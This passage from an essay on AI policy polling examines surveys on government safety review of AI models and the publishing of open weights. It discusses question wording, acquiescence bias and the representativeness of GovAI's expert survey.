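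AIPI wants its polls to influence policy. It said in 2023 that by measuring public opinion it would show policymakers that acting on AI was right on the merits and necessary to represent their constituents, and that it would advocate guardrails and oversight. AIPI says Daniel Colson founded it to advocate ethical oversight of AI and reduce potential catastrophic risks. Readers may not learn this from press coverage. TIME mentioned that AIPI advocates "a more cautious path", but Politico's newsletter called it the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute", which sounds like a neutral pollster.

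A sponsor with a stake in the issue doesn't always get the most favourable number, though. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and lists its result on pausing AI beside one from YouGov alone. In AIPI's poll, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. In YouGov's, 80% strongly or somewhat supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 19% opposed it. YouGov asked about a milder pause, and its poll seems to have given people less room to abstain.

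AIPI also deserves some credit for including the case for openness in its May 2024 question, since CGTN's published results don't include the case against. AIPI's influence probably lies more in its choice of subjects. Right after the open-sourcing question, it asked which goal of AI policy was more important, and 66% chose keeping dangerous models away from bad actors, against 19% for providing AI's benefits to everyone. It didn't ask whether hospitals should be able to run powerful models on their own machines. Supporters of open weights would surely have asked that, and many people who answered no in May 2024 might have said that hospitals should.

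## Public polls on government review before release

Most Americans want powerful AI models checked before companies release them. In June 2026, 65% of voters told AIPI that the government should require such a review, while 22% preferred to leave it voluntary. Polls for other sponsors found between 71% and 89% in favour of various kinds of testing, review or proof of safety. Although none of the questions mentioned weights, the answers imply that most people want an American company to put a leading model through review before publishing its weights. They are much weaker evidence of what people want done about foreign models and altered copies.

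### AIPI's June 2026 questions

AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most questions set out a case for each side before asking for an answer. In each cell below, the first figure is for the first option named on the left.

| Options | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support / oppose government testing | 59% / 23% | 56% / 28% | 65% / 18% | 56% / 21% |
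| Support / oppose a formal safety review | 65% / 19% | 64% / 24% | 66% / 18% | 65% / 16% |
| Required / voluntary review | 65% / 22% | 70% / 19% | 62% / 24% | 62% / 22% |
| Government-led / company-led standards | 62% / 24% | 67% / 23% | 61% / 25% | 57% / 25% |
| Formal review / light-touch oversight | 68% / 20% | 76% / 15% | 64% / 24% | 63% / 23% |
| Focus on safety review / on AI opportunity | 69% / 19% | 74% / 18% | 62% / 23% | 70% / 16% |
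| Support / oppose a bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 71% / 13% | 72% / 15% | 72% / 14% | 69% / 9% |

Government testing got the least support, although the question described companies letting government experts test their models for national security risks, which was already happening. The bill, which would have the companies run the tests, got the most. Voters may like testing more than they like government testers, but other differences in wording probably also explain part of the gap. When AIPI made voters choose, they preferred by 62% to 24% that the government set the standards and judge whether companies meet them.

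Democrats were the most supportive of review when the alternative was a less strict approach, but they were less supportive than Republicans of testing by the federal government. Distrust of the administration may explain this, since 94% of the Democrats in the poll disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president. If so, some of the support for review could shift between the parties when a president from the other party takes office.

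That nine-point gap could also be chance. A simple random sample of about 544 people would have the poll's margin of 4.2 points, and about 190 of them would be Democrats and 185 Republicans. The margin for the gap is then

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 190 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 185) = 0.099

or about 10 points. The parties differed by 12 points on light-touch oversight and again on whether to focus on opportunity, which is slightly more than chance would easily produce. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's own report on the poll, calls partisan differences "negligible" and names an 11-point gap on export controls as the widest, so it seems to have overlooked both. Still, a majority of each party chose review every time. Young voters were less sure, with only half of those under 35 preferring required review to voluntary review.

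AIPI didn't specify in any of these questions what would happen to a model that failed, so the questions cover both review by an office that could stop a release and review by one that could only publish a warning.

### Polls on stopping a release

In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system "if it is found to ...", and 19% opposed it. Support was similar among Democrats (83%) and Republicans (80%). The survey also found that 89% wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful systems before deployment.

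The question about blocking assumes that a risk has already been found, but doesn't specify who found it or how serious it is. Respondents also had no "not sure" option. When Verasight offered one in a question about safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose its developer, Anthropic, and the rest felt they didn't know enough. Many people who would let the government act on a known risk apparently have no firm view on whether the government should be the one to assess it.

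Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 350 strongly supported government testing before release and another 222 somewhat supported it, 76% in total. That is 11 points higher than among Republicans in AIPI's poll. ARI's question attributed the plan to President Trump and gave no argument against it, whereas AIPI's left out his name and included the critics' case. Either difference could explain the gap.

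ARI also asked what should happen if national security experts determined that a new system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. In that case, 81% of the Republican voters would let the government delay public release until the risks had been addressed, and 8% would not. This question is more precise than Verasight's because it specifies the kind of threat and who identifies it.

In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them to the public. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, reported in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) that 76% said yes and 12% said no. The question put the burden of proof on the company, as GovAI's statement on open-sourcing had done.

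Most of these figures come from advocacy groups, opt-in panels or both, but pollsters that use random samples and do no advocacy have found similar attitudes. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random phone numbers, according to the method sheet of a May Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In late September 2026, as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question covered standards in general, not release. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Trump announced the day before the results came out that AI companies had agreed to voluntary outside assessments. The interviews had already ended by then, so the poll doesn't show whether people would consider voluntary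 measures enough.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a probability panel, found that 68% of adults think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The parties were further apart on this question, at 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, perhaps because it leads people to judge the government in power.

### What people chose after hearing both sides

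The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave its respondents far more information than the other pollsters did. In July and August 2025, it gave 1,202 adults from opt-in panels a briefing on AI, followed by five arguments for and five against a proposal for government tests. Experts from each side had reviewed the material.

In the questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 69% of respondents were convinced by the most persuasive objection, that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. The most persuasive arguments in favour convinced 84%, including the argument that companies cut corners on safety testing to beat their competitors to market. At least 53% (84 + 69 − 100) must have found both the political bias and corner-cutting arguments convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, with support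 at 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

Support was high even after people had heard a serious case against the proposal, but the survey didn't measure opinion before the arguments, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Support was also stable, at 81% in a similar survey in March 2024.

However, this proposal covered programs, even simple ones, that make important decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an insurer pays for treatment or an employer hires someone. The tests would check for bias, illegal decisions and weak data security, and a program that failed would not be "approved for general use". A frontier model would need a test only if it was used for such decisions.

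### What the answers imply for a downloadable model

Read literally, the questions have these implications:

| Proposal | Downloadable model | Foreign developer | Copy altered after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI: required review | Review before publication, if the model is among the most advanced | Not specified | No new review |
| Verasight: power to block | Government can stop publication | Only where US law reaches | Too late |
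| ARI: power to delay | Government can postpone publication | Only where US law reaches | Too late |
| Demand Progress: proof of safety | Company proves safety before publication | Not specified | Not specified |
| Maryland: tests before use | Test only if used for important decisions | Same test | Probably a new test |

Publishing a model's weights releases it to the public, so a voter who wants companies to submit their most advanced models for review before any public release should also want review before the weights are published, unless the voter would make an exception for open models. None of the pollsters offered that exception, and there is no obvious reason why many people would want it, since a published model is harder to correct than a hosted one. For a leading American model, support for review before release therefore implies opposition to publishing the weights without review.

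AIPI's polls are weaker evidence of public views on reviewing models slightly behind the leaders, because their questions concern "the most advanced" models. The best open-weight models usually trail those by a few months. A law that applied only to the top few models could miss every open-weight model, while a law that applied above a fixed level of capability would cover more of them every year. Demand Progress avoided this problem by asking about AI companies' systems in general, although its respondents may not have been thinking of small or specialised models.

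AIPI's 2024 question on open-sourcing didn't mention government review, so it doesn't show whether people think a company should be free to publish the weights of a model that has passed review. A pollster would have to ask that separately.

### Models from abroad

AIPI's questions on required review refer to "companies" without specifying their nationality. But American law can't make a company in China submit a model for US government review before publishing it there. The government could instead forbid American businesses to use unreviewed foreign models, or American websites to host them. Such a rule would restrict a model's users instead of its developer. Someone who wants OpenAI's next model reviewed might think it absurd to fine a small firm for running a Chinese one, and none of these polls covered that choice.

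The government can test foreign open models more easily than it can control their release, because it can download them like anyone else. AIPI found that 64% supported and 17% opposed giving a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates both American and foreign systems. The proposal, as AIPI described it, would not give the office the power to keep a model out of the country.

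An international agreement could bring foreign developers under review before they publish. In ARI's poll, 77% of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating AI rules with China. AIPI asked about shared safety standards with other countries and included the objection that these could constrain America while leaving China unrestricted. Support was 55% overall and 49% among Republicans. Neither question mentioned published models, and the two proposals are too different to show how much of the gap in Republican support came from the objection.

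AIPI also found that 70% would require AI companies to have strong cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from getting proprietary technology. The question was about technology that a company wants to keep to itself, so a respondent could support the requirement and still want companies to decide for themselves whether to publish a model. The result therefore doesn't show that these voters oppose open weights, even though publishing a model also gives foreign governments a copy.

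### Copies that users alter

A review before release covers only the version the company submits, not copies that users later alter. The powers described in the Verasight and ARI poll questions would not help with those copies either, because both powers end once the model is released.

The Maryland survey comes closest to addressing altered copies. Its respondents also considered letting the government audit decision-making programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program's summary, reports 78% support. Such an audit could cover a hospital or bank that had altered an open model, wherever the original came from, but not a criminal with a copy on a private machine. The result also doesn't show whether people would want everyone who alters a model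 to get it reviewed before sharing it, a rule that would apply to students and hobbyists as well as companies.

Two of AIPI's results look like stronger evidence against open weights because, taken literally, they would rule out open weights for the most powerful models. The bill that 71% supported called for tests to ensure that powerful systems "cannot be weaponized by bad actors", which hardly any test could ensure for a capable model that anyone can retrain. And 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but nobody can switch off every downloaded copy at once.

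That is probably more than the respondents meant. Many likely understood the bill as a requirement to check for misuse, and the off switch as protection against an AI that escapes human control. AIPI acknowledges that its question didn't specify a mechanism, and it lists possibilities ranging from revoking API access to cutting the power at a data centre.

A required review could test a model with its safeguards in place or, as Seger and colleagues recommended, find out how easily users could remove them. The second test is stricter and could keep many capable models closed. None of these pollsters asked voters which test they want.

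## How question wording changes the answer

In June 2026, AIPI asked the same voters two separate questions that each offered a ban on more powerful AI systems. The ban drew 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was a set of safety rules. Questions about open weights may be just as sensitive to wording, but no pollster appears to have run a split-sample experiment on them, in which randomly chosen groups get different wordings. The likely effects therefore have to be inferred from the logic of the questions and from experiments on other subjects.

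### Five views behind one statement

GovAI's statement was that labs should not open-source a powerful model unless they can show that doing so is "sufficiently safe". Suppose labs build ten powerful models over the next few years. Here is how five experts might respond to the statement, and how many of the ten models each would expect labs to publish if everyone followed that expert's advice (the numbers are invented):

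| View | Answer | Models published |
|---|---|---|
| Labs should never publish, because no powerful model could pass a proper test | Agree | 0 |
| Labs should publish a model only after showing that it is safe | Agree | 4 |
| Publishing is fine, because nearly every model would pass easily | Agree | 9 |
| Labs should publish without having to prove anything | Disagree | 10 |
| Labs should never publish, even with proof of safety | Disagree | 0 |

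The first and last experts want the same outcome but give opposite answers. The third and fourth also give opposite answers, though they differ by only one model out of ten. The survey's 84% agreement therefore doesn't measure how much openness the experts wanted. It would be the same whether nearly all of them or none of them wanted every powerful model kept closed.

The last expert's answer also depends on how they read "unless". Read strictly, the statement rules out publishing without proof and leaves open what a lab should do once it has proof, so this expert could agree. But a child told "you can't go out unless you finish your homework" expects to be allowed out after finishing it. If the expert similarly reads the statement as allowing a lab to publish once it has proof, they should disagree.

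"Sufficiently safe" doesn't specify a standard. A respondent who thinks in terms of marginal risk would approve a model that adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download. Another might want the danger to be below a fixed level, whatever is already available. Only the marginal-risk standard gets easier to meet as open models improve.

The statement also doesn't specify who decides whether a model is safe. A lab might convince its own managers but fail to convince an outside auditor or a government. People who agree on caution can easily disagree about who should decide. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

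### Is abstract wording a flaw?

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because others could work out the details of the widely supported practices.

This is a good defence of the statement on audits. Experts may disagree about who should audit a model and how, but the model is audited either way. With open-sourcing, the details determine whether the lab publishes the weights. A lab judging its own models by a lenient standard could release almost all of them, while a sceptical regulator applying a strict standard would allow almost no releases. Many of the 43 experts who agreed could disagree with each other once somebody specified the standard and who applies it.

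Very abstract statements can get near-unanimous agreement, but that agreement can't settle a dispute about policy. In 2023, GovAI found that 92% of the public agreed that AI should be carefully managed. In an earlier survey of 2,000 people, GovAI randomly replaced "AI" with "robots" or "AI and robots" in this statement, and the answers barely changed. Perhaps people think of AI and robots as much the same thing.

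Vague wording may also lower agreement. One of GovAI's statements for experts was that labs should register large training runs with an "appropriate state actor". The researchers deliberately didn't specify the actor, and they speculated that uncertainty about who it would be explained the statement's relatively low support. Specific wording can cause problems too. Two statements named particular risk management or security frameworks, and 25.5% and 13.7% of respondents chose "I don't know", possibly because they didn't recognise the names.

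### The moving meaning of "powerful"

The models that anyone can download in late 2026 are far more capable than the strongest models of any kind in spring 2023. For a rough idea of the difference, take an estimate that the AI Policy Institute cites: the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. GovAI's survey closed 43 months before December 2026, and Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models at about four months. At the slower rate, that gives

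2^((43 − 4) / 7) = 48

so the best downloadable models should manage tasks roughly 50 times as long as the best models could when the experts answered. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI's lag is for capability in general and not for task length.

If "powerful" means a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, GovAI's rule now covers models that people can easily replace with better downloads, so enforcing it would achieve little. If it means near the frontier, the rule covers systems that the experts had never seen. An expert who would happily have published GPT-4 might want a lot of proof before releasing a frontier model of 2026, while another might have become more relaxed after watching several years of open releases.

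Some of the experts may have been thinking of later models when they answered. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that respondents could have read the statements as being about the next three to five years, or 2026 to 2028 counting from 2023.

If GovAI repeated the statement today, a different result could come from a change in opinion or in the models. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) avoided naming AI systems or companies and kept most questions fairly abstract, so that they would make sense to the public for years or decades. This lets later surveys reuse the same wording, but what people picture when they read it still changes. A good compromise would be to repeat the old question and add one about a specific ability, such as finding security flaws in software.

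### The effect of the alternatives

AIPI's June 2026 poll described three approaches to regulation and offered them two at a time:

- No regulation: users are responsible for any illegal use, and developers face no new rules.
- Guardrails: developers must take safety and security measures against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control.
- A ban: nobody may build systems more powerful than those that exist now until research has proved that they would be safe.

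AIPI had offered similar pairs in January 2025. In each cell below, the first figure is for the first option named on the left.

| Options | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban / no regulation | 48% / 18% | 63% / 17% |
| Ban / guardrails | 20% / 58% | 21% / 66% |
| Guardrails / no regulation | 73% / 7% | 78% / 8% |

The same people answered all three questions in June 2026, so at least 42% of them (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. That is at least two thirds of the people who chose the ban in the first pair. Their answers are consistent if they like guardrails best and no regulation least. It would be misleading to report that 63% of voters want a ban, or that only 21% would accept one.

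Question wording had a similar but smaller effect on answers about local data centres. When the alternative to banning new ones was allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share choosing the ban over no regulation rose by 15 points. The share who were not sure fell by the same amount, from 34% to 19%, and support for no regulation hardly changed. Among people who picked a side, the ban's share rose only from 73% (48 / 66) to 79% (63 / 80). Some of the change may come from the sample, because the later poll surveyed only likely voters, who probably follow politics more closely.

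AIPI also changed the options. In January 2025, the ban applied to systems "larger" than existing ones, and in June 2026 to "more powerful" ones. Existing systems had improved by then, so the later ban would have allowed some models that the earlier one would have stopped. The guardrails were worded more weakly in June 2026. They no longer required a government oversight board to certify a model before a company could release it. People still preferred guardrails to a ban by a wide margin both times.

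AIPI's 2024 question on open-sourcing powerful models had no middle option, and 56% of respondents said no. Many of them might have chosen publication after safety tests if AIPI had offered it, much as most supporters of the ban moved away from it when guardrails were also an option.

### AIPI's claim that wording hardly matters

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says that support for oversight persists however it frames the question. It compares eight questions in which between 59% and 78% of respondents chose oversight, with a ratio of at least five to two in each. This is decent evidence that majority support doesn't depend on a single phrase. But the questions cover different policies, including national security testing, a review like the one for new drugs, and safety standards set by the government. To measure the effect of wording, AIPI would have to describe the same policy in several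 ways.

The AI Policy Institute also says that it used split-sample experiments, but its published results for these questions show no sign of them. In its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break the answers down by group, the entire sample (1,006 or 1,007 people) answered each of the eight questions. Respondents may therefore have tried to keep their answers consistent with their earlier ones.

The highest figure, 78%, comes from a rather lopsided choice. The guardrails option mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the no-regulation option mentioned no benefit, such as faster innovation. In another of the eight questions, the lighter option was meant to help American companies develop AI quickly, and 19% chose it, compared with 8% for no regulation. The questions differed in other ways too, but stating a benefit probably made the lighter option more popular.

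AIPI's results are good evidence that far more voters favour oversight than oppose it. They are weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

### Agreement bias

People tend to choose "agree", "true" or "yes" more often than the opposite, whatever the statement. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. It is a well-known problem with agree/disagree questions, although *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* finds that political scientists frequently overlook it.

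Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) measured the bias in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* by randomly showing people either a claim or its negation. For example, some people read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others read that he had not. Without bias, the share accepting the first statement should match the share rejecting the second. On Cint's platform, which also supplies AIPI's respondents, measured belief in the claims was about 12 points higher with the positive wording. On a better panel, the gap was about 5 points. Cruz and colleagues concluded that attention checks, which AIPI uses, cannot fully correct for a poor panel.

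Those were claims of fact, and the bias may differ for opinions about policy. In a YouGov experiment in Britain, 22% to 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, depending on the wording. When people could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about right", 17% chose "too little".

In GovAI's survey, agreeing meant supporting a restriction on open-sourcing, whereas in UCL's survey of AI researchers, it meant supporting open models. Agreement bias would therefore make the two groups look further apart than they are. It can't explain why so few voters supported open-sourcing in AIPI's 2024 poll, because "yes" was the pro-openness answer. It couldn't plausibly explain all of GovAI's result either, since taking 12 points off 84% still leaves 72%, and experts with settled views are probably less prone to agreement bias than the public.

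One of AIPI's June 2026 statements, structured much like GovAI's, was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 82% agreed. Only 21% of the same people chose the ban over guardrails, so at least 61% agreed with the statement but didn't choose the ban, even though both would halt some development until somebody proved it safe. This gap is much too large for agreement bias alone to explain. The statement came with no alternative, and many respondents may have thought AI smarter than humans was a long way off, whereas the ban would apply immediately.

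### One-sided arguments

Giving a reason for only one side can have a larger effect than the agree/disagree format. YouGov randomly gave Britons one of three questions about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights:

| Wording | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to better control who enters the country | 38% | 41% |
| Agree or disagree: remain, so that everyone has legal protection of their rights | 21% | 61% |
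| Withdraw or stay? (no reasons given) | 20% | 48% |

The margin in favour of staying was 3 points with the first wording and 40 with the second. YouGov noted that the average respondent won't have a particularly strong opinion on this subject, and the same is probably true of open weights.

Arguments made much less difference in the nearest experiment on AI. In April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned only the technology leaders calling for a pause, and 60% when it also mentioned their critics. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is

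1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) = 0.074

or about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Earlier that month, a much larger YouGov poll had found 69% support using the same wording as the 61% version. That poll took place soon after the open letter calling for a pause, and it put different questions first.

Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral version the same month. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, wanted a pause, and that others disagreed. They estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Rethink Priorities suggested that the neutral wording might explain the lower support, but its survey also used a different panel and offered a neutral answer.

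How a question describes AI may matter even more. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier, only 9% did. Monmouth described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something more threatening. The answer options also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the description alone. In 2024, AIPI told respondents that anyone can "use and alter" open-source models. This wording could have had a similar effect, but nobody has tested it against another description.

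### Answers from people without an opinion

Some people answer questions about subjects they have never thought about. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policies that did not exist. Rethink Priorities worried about such "pseudo-opinions" in its poll, because AI risk was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

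The problem also arises in questions about real policies. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, an American security law that most people knew little about. Small changes in wording and answer options shifted opinions greatly, because people searched the question for clues about what to think.

Open-sourcing AI is probably a similar case. AIPI's 2024 question may have been many respondents' first encounter with the debate. Besides the 29% who answered "don't know", others probably had no opinion beforehand either, and may have formed one on the spot from the question's references to biological weapons or to spreading power among the masses.

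Such answers can still be informative. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) point out that people who try to make sense of an unfamiliar topic may be expressing a more general attitude. For example, a voter who has never heard of open weights might say no because they are wary of AI in general. But in online surveys, which include AIPI's, Andersen and colleagues expected most pseudo-opinions to come from people answering quickly without much thought.

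### Better questions

A clearer survey would first explain that a company can keep a model on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download, run and alter, and that it can't take back the copies. It would ask how much respondents had already heard about this, and then continue:

1. Suppose an American company has built an AI model that [ability]. Should the company publish it?
   - Yes, without having to show that it is safe
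   - Yes, but only if [proof]
   - No, whatever any tests find
   - Don't know
2. (For those who chose "only if") Out of ten models like this, how many do you think would pass?
3. (For the same people) Who should decide whether a model has passed: the company, independent testers or the government?

The survey would fill the first blank at random with one of three abilities:

- writes essays and simple programs about as well as the best models of early 2023
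- can find serious security flaws in widely used software
- knows as much about viruses as a leading virologist

It would fill the second with one of two standards of proof:

- tests find no serious danger while the safeguards are working
- tests find no serious danger even after experts have tried to remove the safeguards

Both sides appear among the answers, as Cruz and colleagues recommend, so nobody has to agree or disagree with a single statement. The questions also separate the five views behind GovAI's statement:

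| View | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish, because no model could pass | Only if | 0 |
| Publish only after proof | Only if | Some |
| Publishing is fine, because proof is easy | Only if | 9 or 10 |
| Publish without proof | Yes | |
| Never publish, even with proof | No | |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions, a pollster needs about

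(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,568

people for each. Comparing the three abilities would therefore take about 4,700 respondents, which is feasible, since YouGov's first poll on the AI pause had more than 20,000. An expert survey could never be that large, but it could give every expert all six versions. If most of them required proof only for the model with a virologist's knowledge, it would be clear that they supported GovAI's rule for dangerous models and not for every model near the frontier.

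## Who was invited, who answered and whom they represent

GovAI invited 92 people to take its survey and 51 responded, so the 84% who agreed with its open-sourcing statement were 43 people. How far that figure applies to anyone else depends on how GovAI chose the 92 and what the 41 who didn't respond think.

### The invitation list

GovAI chose sectors first, then organisations, then individuals, so experts could be invited only if they worked somewhere the researchers considered relevant or came to their attention in another way. The researchers considered people's publications and roles, and whether they were likely to be available and willing to take part. Availability and willingness are practical criteria, but they are easier to judge for people you know.

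Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some leading experts and that their list was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team". The list also leaned strongly, and deliberately, towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They argue that the small sample is less of a concern because this field is small and their 92 invitees included many of its leading figures.

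That is a reasonable defence if the survey is meant to represent specialists in AGI safety and governance. But many other people know a lot about open-sourcing, including those who build open models, companies that run them and academics who analyse them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys add scholars from fields such as safety engineering and human-computer interaction, experts from aviation and nuclear power, and people early in their careers. These are good suggestions, but none would specifically bring in developers of open models.

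The paper doesn't break down the 92 invitations by sector. Lab staff made up about half of the respondents, which could be because GovAI invited many of them or because they were more likely to reply.

### The names GovAI published

Thirty-three respondents let GovAI publish their names. They gave these affiliations:

| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| Universities | 10 |
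| Think tanks and research institutes | 5 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| Hugging Face | 1 |
| None given | 3 |

The list includes several people who study catastrophic risks, among them researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It also includes two people from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Some had close ties to GovAI. Robert Trager gave it as his affiliation, and Allan Dafoe founded it before joining DeepMind. Others came from different fields, such as the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman.

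Only two of the 33 listed an organisation for which openness is a large part of its purpose. One is Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, though her scale of release options treats full openness as one choice among several. The other is Andrew Trask, who listed OpenMined along with Oxford. OpenMined makes open-source software that lets outsiders study data and models without getting a copy, so its work is closer to an alternative to publishing weights than an argument for publishing them. Nobody listed Meta, Stability AI or EleutherAI, a research group that had already published several language models. Nobody listed OpenAI or Microsoft either.

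The other 18 respondents (35%) are anonymous, but most of them seem to have worked at labs. About 21 of GovAI's 26 respondents from outside the labs are named, which is enough to show that very few people in that group made or distributed open models.

The list doesn't show how anyone answered, because GovAI collected names in a separate form so that nobody could match them to responses. Solaiman could be among the 43 who agreed or the eight who didn't.

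### The 41 people who did not reply

The simplest way to allow for missing answers is to work out the two extremes. If none of the 41 people who didn't reply would have agreed with the open-sourcing statement, agreement among everyone GovAI invited would be

43 / 92 = 47%

If all of them would have agreed, it would be

(43 + 41) / 92 = 91%

The same method puts the mean between −0.20 and 1.59, compared with 1.25 among those who replied.

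Neither extreme is likely. Only four of the 41 would have to agree for there to be a majority among the 92, so it's fairly safe to say that most of the people on GovAI's list supported the statement. A two-thirds majority would take 19 of them, or 46%, which is likely but less certain. If the people who replied were in effect a random selection from the list, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.843 × 0.157 / 51) × √(41 / 91) = 0.067

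or about 7 points. The last square root shrinks the margin because GovAI heard from more than half of the people it was trying to measure.

But people don't reply at random. Some of the 41 were presumably just busy, and GovAI suspected that spam filters had caught some of its emails, so it sent extra reminders in the final three days. Neither reason has much to do with people's views on open-sourcing. It would be more worrying if some people saw a survey about "AGI labs", thought AGI was overblown, and deleted it. If such people are also more relaxed about publishing weights, the true figure for all 92 is below 84%.

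A sample can also be skewed before anyone sends an invitation. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered attendees of a "summit on existential security". A commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend such an event.

### Why a high response rate doesn't fix a narrow list

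Schuett and colleagues note that their response rate of 55.4% is high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. A high rate limits how much the 41 invitees who did not respond could change the result, but it provides no information about people who were not invited.

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts. Two hundred are safety specialists, of whom 90% support some rule, and 800 do other work, of whom 50% support it (the numbers are invented). Support in the whole field is

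(200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 58%

If a survey invites only the specialists and all of them answer, it will find 90% support, which is 32 points above the 58% among all 1,000 people. Inviting all 1,000 would give a result near 58% even if only 10% replied, as long as supporters and opponents were equally likely to reply.

GovAI's result could be quite accurate for the specialists GovAI set out to survey. It is wrong in this way only if someone uses it to describe AI experts in general.

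### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, which pays experts to review research papers publicly, commissioned two evaluations of GovAI's survey. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the survey highly and considered it valuable for policy. It also discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

The GovAI paper's published scores are decent but not outstanding among papers evaluated by The Unjournal. Reinstein (2025), in *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal*, reports that one evaluator thought the paper deserved a journal of tier 4.0 on a five-point scale and would probably be published in one of tier 3.5. The average deserved tier for the 45 papers analysed was 3.84, and 28 of them scored at least 4. Reinstein wrote the analysis with a lot of help from an AI system and advises readers to check it against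 the original evaluations. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, ranked 45 evaluated papers by their average overall rating from human experts, and GovAI's came 31st. The Unjournal picks papers that it expects to be influential, so a place in the lower half of that list isn't a bad mark.

*Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (david_reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes the main criticisms, which are more useful than the scores. Besides noting that safety-minded people were over-represented, the first evaluator worried that the statements measured agreement in principle without asking respondents to weigh trade-offs. For example, respondents weren't asked whether they would still support third-party audits that significantly delayed products. The open-sourcing statement likewise doesn't mention what researchers and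 small companies would lose if a lab kept its weights private.

The second evaluator pointed out that GovAI had taken some of its statements from what labs were already doing or planning, so lab staff may simply have been endorsing their employers' practices. This is a fair concern about the survey as a whole, but it doesn't fit the open-sourcing result very well. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already kept their best models closed in 2023, so I would expect lab staff to support the open-sourcing statement more than other respondents did, but they supported it slightly less.

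The evaluators also questioned how much the paper claimed. One, for instance, thought its conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk management might be true, but couldn't see how it followed from a survey of opinions. GovAI's blog post about the results had "Broad Expert Consensus" in its title, by which Schuett and colleagues meant consensus on many of the practices. If the word refers to the respondents, it is fair for audits, where all but one of the 51 agreed. It is too strong for open-sourcing, where seven disagreed.

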